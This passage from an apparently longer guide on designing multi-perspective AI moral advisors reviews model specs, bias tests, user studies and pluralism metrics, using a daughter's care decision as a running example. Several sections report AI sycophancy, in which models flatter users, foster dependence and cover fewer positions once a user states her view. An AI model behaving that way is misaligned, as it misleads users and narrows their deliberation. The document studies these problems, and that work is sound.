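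Most builders will start from a commercial model whose developer already has rules for contested questions. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). Under the October 2025 edition, models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support when answering factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance.

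OpenAI exempts fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, from balanced treatment, and says its models should plainly call them wrong. It also exempts questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. In one of its examples, the model should say that it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. Someone who thinks good results never excuse a wrong act might disagree, so OpenAI made a moral judgment when it treated the question as unambiguous.

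Where several views deserve a hearing, OpenAI wants them to get attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence are two of the rules for allotting space, and they can conflict. On the flu jab, OpenAI's separate rule for factual questions resolves the conflict. On the promise, there is no evidence to consult, so space would depend on acceptance alone, and the care home would get the most because more people favour it.

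Balance is OpenAI's default, but users can ask for one side of an argument, and developers can instruct a model to argue from a fixed point of view. An openly Confucian persona is therefore within the rules. OpenAI concedes that users may not know when a developer has set a fixed point of view, which is a good reason for an advisor to label every persona. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false premises like the brother's, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

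Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out the aim of treating opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, and describes a test for this. The test gives a model two opposite requests, for example to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens it (eWeek, *Anthropic*). An AI grader compares the two replies for even-handedness, and the test also measures whether the model acknowledges counterarguments and how often it refuses. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These models are now old, and the scores depend partly on the grader. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude as a grader seemed to give more weight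 than GPT-5 did to whether the two replies matched in substance and presentation.

OpenAI writes its exemptions into its rules, whereas in a paired test they depend on which pairs the testers choose. A model that argued equally well that the flu jab causes flu and that it doesn't would score highly for even-handedness while creating a false balance. Even the healthcare pair contains factual questions, such as how many people gained insurance. A builder who borrows the method should therefore screen every pair for factual errors first. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition or measure.

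### Checking a draft answer

A builder can put each draft through these checks, or have a second model do so and review a sample by hand.

1. Mark every claim as a fact, a value judgment or a mixture, and split the mixtures.
2. State settled facts once, outside the perspectives. Correct errors there, and say how uncertain the other facts are.
3. Delete any disagreement that none of the perspectives actually has.
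4. Write down the rule that set the length of each view. If a view got more room because it is popular, tell the user.
5. Swap the descriptions of two opposing views. If "claims", "traditional" or "difficult to defend" now looks unfair, it was unfair before.
6. Reverse the order and give each version to different readers. If they come away favouring different options, rewrite the opening and the ending.
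7. Ask people on each side whether the answer fairly includes their view. Ask someone who knows the subject whether anything in it is false, and don't let a good result on the first question make up for a bad one on the second.

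## How users choose among the perspectives

An answer can treat every view fairly and still leave the user unsure which mentor to consult. Suppose the daughter has read a balanced account of her three options, and the advisor then offers her a consequentialist mentor, a Kantian, a care ethicist and a Confucian. To tell which of them would judge her situation best, she would need much of the moral judgment she is seeking from them.

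### Choosing without expertise

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that only someone who knows medicine can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Patients now rely instead on licences and on records of who recovered. Moral mentors have no such record, because anyone counting how many of a Kantian mentor's users did the right thing would first have to decide what the right thing was.

Volkman and Gabriels object to a moral oracle because nobody could check its answers. The same objection applies to their own design, because a user who has to pick one of four mentors is no better able to check the mentors' answers.

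One reply is that people can recognise a good reason they could not have produced. Someone stuck on a crossword clue can often see at once that a friend's answer is right. Likewise, the daughter may never have wondered what her father meant by "care home" when she made the promise, but she may see that the question matters as soon as a mentor asks it. She could then judge the mentors by their reasons, without knowing any moral theory.

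Users can't check a moral reason the way they can check whether a crossword answer fits the squares. When a user feels she recognizes a good reason, she may only be enjoying hearing something she already believed. Experiments by Landes, Francis and Everett suggested that people may also be better at rejecting nonsense than at ranking serious arguments.

Another reply is that comparing mentors teaches people to judge them. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, take this idea from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill gave three reasons to engage with an opposing view: it may be right, it may be wrong but contain part of the truth, and even if it is wholly wrong, answering it shows people why they hold their own view, which otherwise becomes "dead dogma". If Mill is right, the daughter doesn't have to choose well the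 first time. After the Kantian asks whether her father can release her from the promise, she may notice that the Confucian never raises the question. But this only helps if she consults a second mentor, and a tired user may stop at one.

A poor choice of mentor also matters more if it rules out hearing from the others. A user who is only choosing which answer to read first loses a few minutes by choosing badly, but if the mentor she picks answers all her questions from then on, a bad choice could shape her whole decision.

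### What people chose when three advisors disagreed

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested which advisors people prefer when the advisors disagree. The participants, 121 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom, first completed a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They rated how closely each of the 21 people it describes resembled them. The researchers used the ratings to work out which of two competing values, such as caring for friends and personal achievement, each participant ranked higher.

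Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots named after colours. In one dilemma, a best friend's thirtieth birthday party clashes with preparing for an important presentation at work. The table shows the replies for someone who ranks care above achievement, and how often participants chose each type of advisor across all eight dilemmas.

| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
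|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the user's values and favoured decision | Go to the party | Your friend needs you there | 31% |
| Shares only the decision | Go to the party | It shows that you are reliable under pressure | 29% |
| Shares only the values | Stay at home and prepare | You can't be a warm friend when you are worn out | 40% |
| Shares neither | Stay at home and prepare | The presentation is a test of your competence | Not offered |

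After reading the three replies, participants said which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the advisor that shared only their values 8.3 percentage points more often than the fully aligned one (p = .006), and 10.1 points more often than the one that shared only their decision (p = .002). Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an advisor that shows them an alternative, as long as its reasons start from something they care about.

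That would be good news for a multi-perspective advisor, but the experiment's design allows other explanations. Two of the three replies always recommended the same option, so the third always stood out. The two advisors that agreed also split the support for their option, and together they received 60% of the choices. Separate readers rated how much the reasons differed between replies with the same recommendation, and the average was only 3.02 out of 5. Many participants may therefore have seen two very similar advisors and a different third one.

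Those ratings are also evidence against the hope that people will choose advisors by the reasons they give. Participants who saw one reply at a time could usually identify the value behind it. But when two advisors recommended the same thing, participants showed no detectable preference for the one whose reasons matched their own values.

A less flattering explanation is that people liked having a respectable excuse. In four of the dilemmas, caring for others conflicted with personal success, and 88% of participants ranked the caring values higher. For most of them, the advisor that shared only their values therefore recommended the self-serving option for unselfish reasons. It told them, for example, to take a better-paid job at an ethically questionable company because they could press for better conduct from the inside. Participants preferred this advisor more strongly in these four dilemmas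 than in the others. The daughter might welcome a mentor who told her that a care home would let her be a loving daughter again instead of an exhausted nurse. That reason could be both good and convenient, and the experiment can't show which quality appealed to people.

Ninety-five participants explained their overall favourite in their own words. The most common explanation, which 31 gave, was that the advisor matched their own views. Ten of those 31 had picked the advisor that shared only their values. Eighteen participants said the advisor was balanced or fair, even though the researchers had instructed the model that wrote the replies never to mention the merits of the other option. Designers should therefore be wary of asking users whether a mentor is balanced.

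The fourth type of reply most resembles advice from an unfamiliar tradition. If the daughter leans towards keeping her father at home because she gave her word, a consequentialist mentor who recommends the care home because of the risk of another fall opposes both her decision and her reasons. Park and colleagues wrote replies of this kind but never showed them, so their study provides no evidence on whether she would choose such a mentor. The study also covers an unusual kind of dilemma, chosen because two opposed values each clearly favoured one option. Most of the 200 everyday dilemmas the researchers started from set more compatible values against each other. A common type involved caring for one person at the expense of a family's stability, which is much closer to the daughter's problem.

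### Asking an advisor and letting it act

In the second half of the study, participants chose among the same three advisors for new tasks, without seeing what any of them would say, and could now refuse all three. For six tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 between charities and choosing job candidates, participants said which advisor they would consult and which they would let act for them. For five messages from friends who wanted advice, they chose between writing the reply themselves and letting an advisor draft it.

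Among people who accepted at least one advisor, the earlier preference for the advisor that shared only their values weakened. The difference shifted by 12.9 points towards the fully aligned advisor (p = .001), and no advisor had a significant lead. Participants refused every advisor in 12% of cases when the advisor would be consulted, 27% when it would draft and 38% when it would act. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so different tasks can't explain the rise from 12% to 38%. The shift in preference is harder to interpret, because the tasks, the option to refuse and the missing replies all changed at once.

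An advisor that leaves the decision to its user fills the consulting role, which people refused least often. But the third of participants with the strongest preference for one value over the other refused to consult any advisor 17% of the time, compared with 5% for the third with the weakest preference. If the same is true of moral mentors, the people with the firmest views may be the least likely to open the list. The daughter might also be willing to ask a mentor about her brother but refuse to let it write to him.

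### Evidence that people look for agreement

Park and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that people prefer AI responses that share their views, including Myra Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. As the paper's title indicates, the harm goes beyond a poor choice of advisor. A mentor who assures the daughter that her brother is being unreasonable may please her, lead her to return for more advice, and make her less willing to settle things with him.

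The two findings can both be true. A sycophantic model agrees with something the user has said, but Park's participants had not taken a position on the dilemmas they read, which the researchers had written. It is easier to hear the other side of a stranger's problem than of your own after you have told a chatbot, "I am not putting him in a home."

*In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* describes three studies of people who already had views on political topics such as immigration. The researchers looked for selective exposure, the tendency to seek information that supports one's existing views. In the first study, 1,041 people in two samples wrote prompts for ChatGPT. Their prompts showed only limited signs of selective exposure, and no sign that they avoided opposing information. In the second, 970 people read a response that agreed with their view, disagreed with it or was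 balanced. They rated the disagreeing responses as the least credible, and reading one made them seek more information that agreed with them. In the third, 495 people looked at previews of ChatGPT's responses and selected more arguments that agreed with their views than disagreed.

People may therefore be more one-sided when they pick from visible conclusions than when they type a question. The studies measured different behaviour, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to show each mentor's verdict in the menu. If the daughter sees "Confucian: keep him at home" next to "Consequentialist: choose the care home", she can pick a conclusion without reading any argument.

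Wolff (2026) gave people conflicting moral advice in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg. In one study, 361 German speakers answered four dilemmas, two about sacrificing lives and two about everyday conflicts. Each dilemma came with two short pieces of advice, both written by ChatGPT, but one was attributed to an AI and the other to a human advisor shown in a photograph.

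When the AI and human advisors agreed, people tended to follow them. In the life-and-death dilemmas, the odds of a utilitarian choice were about eight times as high when both gave utilitarian advice as when both argued against it. When the advisors disagreed, people followed each about equally often. Each extra point in the AI's helpfulness rating roughly doubled the odds of following the AI, and each extra point in the human's rating roughly halved them.

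This could mean that people recognised the more useful advice, but Wolff warns that they may have called an advisor helpful because it recommended what they already preferred. The study didn't record people's preferences before they read the advice, so it can't distinguish these explanations. It also compared an AI with a human, so it doesn't show how people choose between two AI mentors from different traditions.

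The photographs did make a difference in the life-and-death dilemmas, though, where people were more likely to follow the human advisor if they saw that advisor as similar to themselves or of the same sex. If a menu gives each mentor a face, the daughter may pick the woman of about her own age, whichever theory she represents.

### Whether consulting AI brings in more perspectives

Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, ran a small pilot on whether AI helps people encounter different perspectives, which they must do before they can learn from comparing them. Twenty-nine people wrote about a company that knew of a defect in its product but had not fully told its customers. Choi told ten of them not to use AI, let ten choose, and required nine to use it. Choi also told everyone to consider different stakeholders, counterarguments, risks and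 alternative perspectives.

Three coders counted the distinct perspectives in each answer, such as those of customers, shareholders or regulators, and the types of argument people raised against their own position. The coders didn't know which group each answer came from.

| Group | Average number of perspectives | Average number of counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| AI forbidden | 0.87 | 1.47 |
| AI optional | 0.87 | 1.53 |
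| AI required | 2.30 | 1.96 |

The groups differed significantly in the number of perspectives (p = .012) but not in the number of counterarguments (p = .626). Most people in every group recommended telling the customers, so the conclusion did not obviously change with the number of perspectives.

The evidence is weak. Choi recruited the three groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and used one dilemma that most people were likely to answer in the same way. People who had to use AI may also have copied its list of stakeholders into their answers without thinking. That group had only nine people, so a few unusually thorough answers could have raised its average considerably.

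Only one of the seven people in the optional group who described their AI use had used it at all, so most users may not read a list of mentors under an "explore further" button. The AI group raised more perspectives but not significantly more objections to their own position, so designers who want an advisor to challenge the user probably have to build that in deliberately.

### Free choice and a labelled menu

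The simplest arrangement lets users pick any mentor at any time, as Volkman and Gabriels envisaged. It respects users' freedom and is easy to build, but they can pick whichever mentor will agree with them, and newcomers have only names to go on. A newcomer can't tell from the name "Kantian" what that mentor would ask her, and she may skip "Confucian" because she isn't Chinese.

In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall proposes a menu for political questions that visibly labels every slant. Hall mainly worries that a chatbot will quietly infer a user's politics from past conversations and answer accordingly. The user would get a one-sided answer without knowing that it was one-sided or that other answers were available.

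Hall built a rough prototype in which the user first receives a neutral answer and can then ask for one from an openly ideological persona. This order has some support from earlier research by Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones, and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. Hall also describes three ways to fit the choice into an ordinary chatbot:

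- The chatbot answers and then invites the user to see an analysis from a named point of view. This interrupts the user least, but people may rarely accept.
- It shows answers from different points of view side by side. Users can't miss the disagreement, but they may dislike reading several answers, and someone has to decide which views to show.
- The user picks a persona before the conversation starts. This makes the choice most explicit, but users may end up in an echo chamber or forget what they picked.

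Hall reports no user tests of any of them. The proposal also suits politics better than personal ethics. Most American voters know roughly what a libertarian or a conservative persona will say, and many know which one they agree with. The daughter doesn't know what each moral theory would say or which one she agrees with, so she can see from a label that the advisor has taken a side but can't use it to decide which side is worth hearing.

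A menu could help her more by listing the question each mentor starts from. For example:

- "What would each choice do to everyone's lives?" (consequentialist)
- "Can your father release you from your promise?" (Kantian)
- "What do he and you each need, and who is looking after you?" (care ethics)
- "How can you still be a daughter to him if someone else does the work?" (Confucian)

She can tell which of these questions she hasn't considered, even if she has never heard of the theories. The questions also reveal less about the mentors' conclusions than a preview would. This approach assumes that people can recognise what matters when they see it, but she only has to judge whether a question is new to her, which is easier than judging whether the answer is right. Nobody seems to have tested such a menu, and she could still choose the most comfortable question.

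### Assigning an opponent

An advisor can also choose the mentor, and deliberately pick one who disagrees with the user. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built a prototype called CONSIDER for disputes such as abortion, immigration and war. They call these radical moral disagreements because each side's views are closely tied to people's identities and the two sides often have no principled middle ground. They want users to understand their own values and exactly where the other side departs from them. They don't count a user's move towards the centre as a success.

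A conversation with CONSIDER has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. One AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It then writes a summary for the user to correct or confirm.
3. A second agent writes a profile of a realistic opponent, including its core values, its main claims and the commitments it won't give up.
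4. A third agent argues from this profile. It asks questions as well as making objections, and tries to establish whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
5. Other models analyse the transcript. They list points of agreement and disagreement, assess how far the user acknowledged uncertainty, and show which moral concerns came up most.

The third stage is meant to counter sycophancy by giving the opponent a fixed position in a written profile. If one model invented the opposing view during the conversation, it might gradually adopt the user's wording and assumptions until little disagreement remained.

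If the user only has to say what she thinks, she doesn't need the expertise to choose a perspective. But the model then has to choose an opponent for her, and it may draw on only a narrow range. If scholars and adherents have already checked an advisor's mentors, the advisor could pick one of those instead of inventing a new one.

The advisor could use the rankings from the earlier scoring table to choose a mentor who disagrees with the daughter. If she leans towards caring for her father herself, the consequentialist mentor is the obvious opponent, because it ranks that option last. If she leans towards the care home, either the duty-based or the Confucian mentor could oppose her, because both rank it last. If she leans towards the live-in carer, which all three rank second, she would need one mentor to argue for caring for him herself and another to argue for the care home. Using the rankings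 also avoids comparing scores between theories.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026, and the discussion produced a list of seven risks. The examples below illustrate these risks with the daughter's case.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Displacement of real conversations | She argues with the chatbot every evening and never talks to her brother |
| Belief offloading | She adopts the chatbot's summary of her values instead of working out her own |
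| Homogeneity of values | Every opponent has a different name but the same modern Western outlook |
| Techno-solutionism | Her local council offers her the chatbot when she needs a night carer |
| Entrenchment | An attack on her choice makes her defend it more stubbornly |
| Playing to win | She looks for flaws in the opponent's case and ignores what is right in it |
| Psychological harm | After a sleepless night, she reads that she is abandoning her father |

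The ChatGPT studies offer some indirect evidence for the risk of entrenchment, because reading a response that contradicted their view led people to look for agreement. CONSIDER's only safeguard against belief offloading is the step where users confirm or amend its summary, which Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call a partial check. They also recommend that future versions detect distress and adjust the intensity of the argument.

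Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values. It can't look up evidence, so an opponent could repeat a false claim about dementia care with no way to check it. The designers also admit that CONSIDER assumes a liberal tradition of individual choice and open debate. A user who believes she should consult her elders about a duty to her father may find it disrespectful to argue the point with a machine.

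The daughter's situation differs in another way from the disputes CONSIDER was built for. Someone with a settled view on abortion may need an opponent, but she has been arguing with herself for weeks. If she is evenly torn, she has no position for an assigned opponent to argue against, so the advisor should offer her the four questions instead.

### Reading an opposing view before choosing

A lighter version would ask the user which way she is leaning, show her one short argument against that position, and then let her choose any mentor. She would see at least one serious objection but keep control of the conversation. Choi cites evidence that actively considering opposing arguments can reduce bias, including a 1984 study by Charles Lord and colleagues.

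This could backfire. The user might dismiss the opposing case and go straight to a mentor who agrees with her, as the second ChatGPT study suggests, or she might give in to the opposing case too easily. In another study in Wolff's dissertation, people made a decision, received advice from an AI or a human, and then decided again. Their decisions were much less stable when the advice opposed their first choice. An advisor that always argues against the user's first thought may lead her to replace one unexamined answer with another.

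The wording might reduce both dangers. On the most hopeful reading of Park's results, she may take an objection more seriously if it starts from something she cares about. If she leans towards the care home because she wants her father to be safe, the advisor could begin with the distress and confusion that a move may cause someone with dementia, then turn to the promise. It should also explain why she is reading this argument: "You are leaning towards the care home, so here is the best case against it. If you had leaned towards the live-in carer, you would have read the case against that." She then has less reason to take the objection as the advisor's own recommendation.

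The opposing case should appear by default, because users often leave optional features unused, but it should be short and easy to skip. The list of questions can follow, with every mentor available and none preselected. After the user has heard from one mentor, the advisor can mention a consideration that this mentor left out and name another who would raise it. If the user comes back the next day, the advisor should show the whole list again instead of reopening the last mentor used.

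## Measuring the perspectives against real human opinion

Even with the best menu, the daughter can choose only from the perspectives that the advisor contains, and its designers may have missed some. The designers can look for gaps by comparing the advisor's answer with the positions that real people take.

1. Choose a population, such as British adults or people who look after a parent.
2. Ask a sample of them the daughter's question. Let them answer in their own words, with reasons, and group the answers that take the same position.
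3. Match each position in the advisor's answer to the positions that people gave.
4. Score the matches.

The second step needs a reasonably large sample. If 5% of the population hold a position, a sample of 20 has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them. With 60 people, the chance falls to about one in twenty.

### A worked measurement

Suppose the survey finds five positions, and the advisor's answer contains four. All the numbers are invented.

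| Position | People who hold it | In the advisor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A care home, because he is safest there | 40% | Yes |
| 2. A live-in carer, because that keeps the promise and lets her rest | 30% | Yes |
| 3. She should care for him herself, because he is her father | 15% | No |
| 4. He should decide, for as long as he can | 10% | Yes |
| 5. She and her brother should take turns | 5% | No |
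| Hire a night carer for two weeks before deciding anything | 0% | Yes |

The earlier invented survey offered only three options, so people who wanted the father to decide or the brother to help would have had to pick the closest one.

Let H be the set of positions that people hold and M the set in the advisor's answer. Wu and Bodhwani define two scores:

coverage = (positions in both M and H) / (positions in H)

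validity = (positions in both M and H) / (positions in M)

Coverage is 3/5, or 0.60, and validity is 3/4, or 0.75. The share of people whose position appears in the answer is 40% + 30% + 10% = 80%.

Another measure compares how much space each position gets with how many people hold it. If P(y) is the share of people who hold position y and Q(y) is its share of the answer, the total variation distance is

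TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The advisor gives each of its four positions a quarter of the answer. The differences, in the order of the table, are 0.15, 0.05, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25. They add up to 0.80, and the distance is half of that, 0.40. This means 40% of the answer's space would have to move to other positions for each position's share to match its popularity.

Some researchers prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Here it is 0.26, using base-2 logarithms. Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0.51. Because the two names are easily confused, Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which one they report.

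### What each number leaves out

Coverage depends on how finely the researchers group the answers. If they split position 1 into "he is safest there" and "she needs her own life back", and the advisor mentions both, coverage rises to 4/6, or 0.67. If they split position 3 instead, it falls to 3/6, or 0.50, even though the advisor's answer is the same. A position also counts as fully covered if the advisor gives it a single vague sentence, so coverage can't detect tokenism.

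An advisor that mentioned only the care home would have a perfect validity of 1.00. Suggesting a night carer lowers validity because nobody in the survey thought of it, although it may be the most useful idea in the answer.

The share of people represented favours popular positions. If the advisor dropped both the night carer and the father's right to decide, it would still represent 70% of people and its validity would rise to 1.00, even though it would no longer consider whether the father should have a say.

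The distance is the least useful of the four numbers for a map of options. An answer that gave all five positions equal space would have a distance of 0.30, and so would an answer that split its space equally between only the two most popular positions. The distance is better suited to testing for distributional pluralism. For a map, the designer should report coverage and validity together, and list the missing and unmatched positions by name.

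### From opinion polls to people's own words

The first large tests used multiple-choice polls. OpinionQA, from 2023, compared models' answers with American survey data and found large differences from various demographic groups, according to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026). GlobalOpinionQA, by Esin Durmus and colleagues, extended the comparison to national populations and found that models leaned towards Western views. These tests show whether a model picks the same options as a population, but a moral advisor writes paragraphs that can each contain several positions.

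*Modular Pluralism* (2024) instead scored written replies to 3,132 situations, each with a list of relevant values. A language model judged how many of those values each reply reflected. The lists came from ValuePrism, the largely machine-written dataset that Fu and colleagues later used for training. Newer tests take their lists from people.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the people who hold each view do the matching. Their test, OvertonBench, used 1,208 participants who resembled the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. It had 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 mostly on everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

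For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, rated how well the answers of eight models represented it on a scale from 1 to 5, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4, which meant "mostly represented". The table shows average coverage, adjusted for question difficulty.

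| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The average was 0.39, or 0.48 when each viewpoint was weighted by how many people held it. All eight answers together covered only 69% of the viewpoints. An imaginary model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have had a weighted score of 0.52, higher than every real model except DeepSeek V3. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes it harder for the group's average to reach 4.

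The threshold may also penalize answers that lay out several options. A woman whose view gets one fair sentence out of six could reasonably say that the answer only partly represents her, so some of the missing coverage may reflect views that the models included but kept short.

The grouping causes a different problem, because unweighted coverage counts a viewpoint held by one person as much as one held by 20. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two of the 13 viewpoints, but 82% of participants held one of those two. On the death penalty, it covered two of nine viewpoints, and only 3% of participants held either. Each question had about 60 participants, so 3% is two people, one for each viewpoint.

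The groups reflect real differences. Participants agreed 85% of the time when voting on statements from their own group and 49% of the time when voting on statements from other groups. But 49% is high enough to show that many groups overlapped.

DeepSeek V3 ranked last on the political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini ranked first on the political questions and second to last on the others. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found o4-mini the best overall. All eight models are now old, but the change in rankings between political and other questions is a good reason not to choose a model for the daughter's question based on how well it did on gun control.

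### Coverage and political neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with ratings collected by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who asked people which of two answers leaned further towards one American party. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral (r = −0.41). A model can look neutral by giving one bland centrist answer that leaves out minority views, and a model that states several views plainly may strike some readers as biased.

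*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites this correlation as proof that covering many viewpoints differs from giving safe, centrist answers. The correlation doesn't prove this, because the comparison had only seven models and 15 questions, and a correlation of this size among seven models could easily be due to chance. But the distinction doesn't depend on the correlation. For example, the answer "every family is different" favours neither side of the daughter's dilemma, yet it covers none of the five positions in the survey.

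### Comparing answers with what people write

Asking hundreds of people to rate every new version of an advisor is slow and expensive. To avoid this, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes human opinions from existing discussions. Its method, PluralEval, breaks comments into single claims, groups claims that express the same opinion, and checks which groups a model's answer covers. The paper applies the method to WildSCOPE, a collection of about 1,200 Reddit threads.

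They found that models covered fewer positions once the user had revealed her own belief. A designer can test an advisor for this by asking about the father twice, adding "I am not putting him in a home" the second time. If the first answer covers four positions and the second covers two, the advisor is leaving out disagreement when the user has already made up her mind and may most need to hear it.

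In the published peer reviews, one reviewer objected that the method mostly records whether a view is present and doesn't count how many people hold it. Mundada and colleagues replied that they followed the usual definition of Overton pluralism. They have a point, since Sorensen and colleagues define the Overton window as a set of answers without frequencies. The reviewer also noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and the researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit. The paper's editor asked for evidence that people perceive higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic.

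The same reviewer's summary also mentions a finding that models were poor at ranking opinions by popularity. A designer therefore can't replace the survey by asking the model what most people think.

Both tests treat 1.0 as a perfect score, although even a second group of people might not give every position that the first group gave. Yang and colleagues measured this in creative writing. They collected two equal samples of human responses and checked how much of the first sample the second covered, then how much of it model responses covered. Software converted each text into a point in space, with similar meanings close together. A human response counted as covered if a model's response lay within a fixed distance of it.

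| Task | Models' coverage | Second human sample's coverage | Models' responses near a human one | Second human sample's responses near a human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New uses for everyday objects | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Listing unrelated words | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The last two columns resemble validity. The five small open models wrote human-like responses more reliably than other humans did, but covered at most about half as much of the human range. They missed unusual responses most often. Making their output more random raised coverage of uses for objects from 0.21 to 0.50, but lowered the share of human-like responses from 0.97 to 0.92.

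None of these tasks involves a moral question, and the method may work badly on moral positions. "She should keep her promise" and "she need not keep her promise" have opposite meanings but share most of their words, so the software might place them close together. The use of a second human sample is still worth copying. If 60 people cover 80% of the positions that another 60 gave about the father, an advisor's score of 0.60 looks much better against that 0.80 than against a maximum of 1.0. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* used the same kind of comparison on book reviews.

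### The pluralistic moral gap

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. It used 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 judgments by commenters, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each commenter said whether the behaviour was acceptable and why. The researchers asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it.

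The gap on each dilemma is the absolute difference between the model's share of "acceptable" judgments and people's share. With only two possible answers, this equals the total variation distance. The gap averaged 0.25 for the best GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models and 0.22 for a panel that mixed all the models. It was small where people agreed and grew as they disagreed more. Where people split almost evenly, it reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel, because models kept giving one judgment, usually "acceptable".

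This matters less for an advisor that presents several positions than for one that gives a verdict. What Russo and colleagues found about reasons is more relevant. They sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 types. The ten types each group mentioned most made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's, and nine of the ten were the same for both. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

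An advisor could therefore include four voices that all argue from autonomy. The Kantian might cite the father's right to release his daughter from the promise, the care ethicist her right to a life of her own, and the consequentialist the independence he would lose in a home. A designer could check for this by comparing the values behind each voice with the reasons people gave in the survey.

The comparison has weaknesses. A model identified the values in both sets of reasons, and it may have spread people's reasons over more types of value because their wording was looser. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post, then kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum. This reduced the risk that models were repeating judgments they had memorised, but the remaining dilemmas may be unusual.

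Russo and colleagues then prompted models with sets of values drawn from those people typically mention for each topic. This improved the models' match with people's judgments by 64.3% but increased the variety of the models' values by only 13.1%.

### Whose opinions count

The choice of population can change every score, even if the advisor's answer stays the same. Suppose the researchers repeat the invented survey with people who look after a parent. Of these, 15% choose the care home, 30% the live-in carer and 25% care by the daughter. Another 5% would let the father decide, 15% would have the brother take turns, and 10% suggest a night carer because they have hired one themselves.

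| Score | Adults in general | People who look after a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Validity | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| People represented | 80% | 60% |
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The answer matches the carers better by the first two measures and worse by the others. A company could choose whichever population and measure made its product look best, so it should publish both choices before collecting any data.

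An overall score can also hide large errors about the groups within a population. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. In one group, 80% prefer option A, and in the other, 20% do. If a model swaps the two groups' figures, it still predicts 50% overall, so its distance from the whole population is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.60. An advisor might tell the daughter that carers favour the care home and other people favour care by the family, when the opposite is true.

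For the daughter, people who have looked after a parent seem the better reference group, because they know what the work involves. But they may share a bias, since someone who gave up her job to keep her father at home has a reason to think it was right. The views of care home residents would be a useful check on both groups, but surveys that contact people at private addresses would miss them.

Nobody seems to have done this kind of survey yet. All four studies of Overton pluralism that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria used a single general population, and none measured which positions a particular country or group finds reasonable. Surveying a small group also brings more sampling error. If 5% of 100 carers surveyed want the brother to take turns, the true figure for all carers could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

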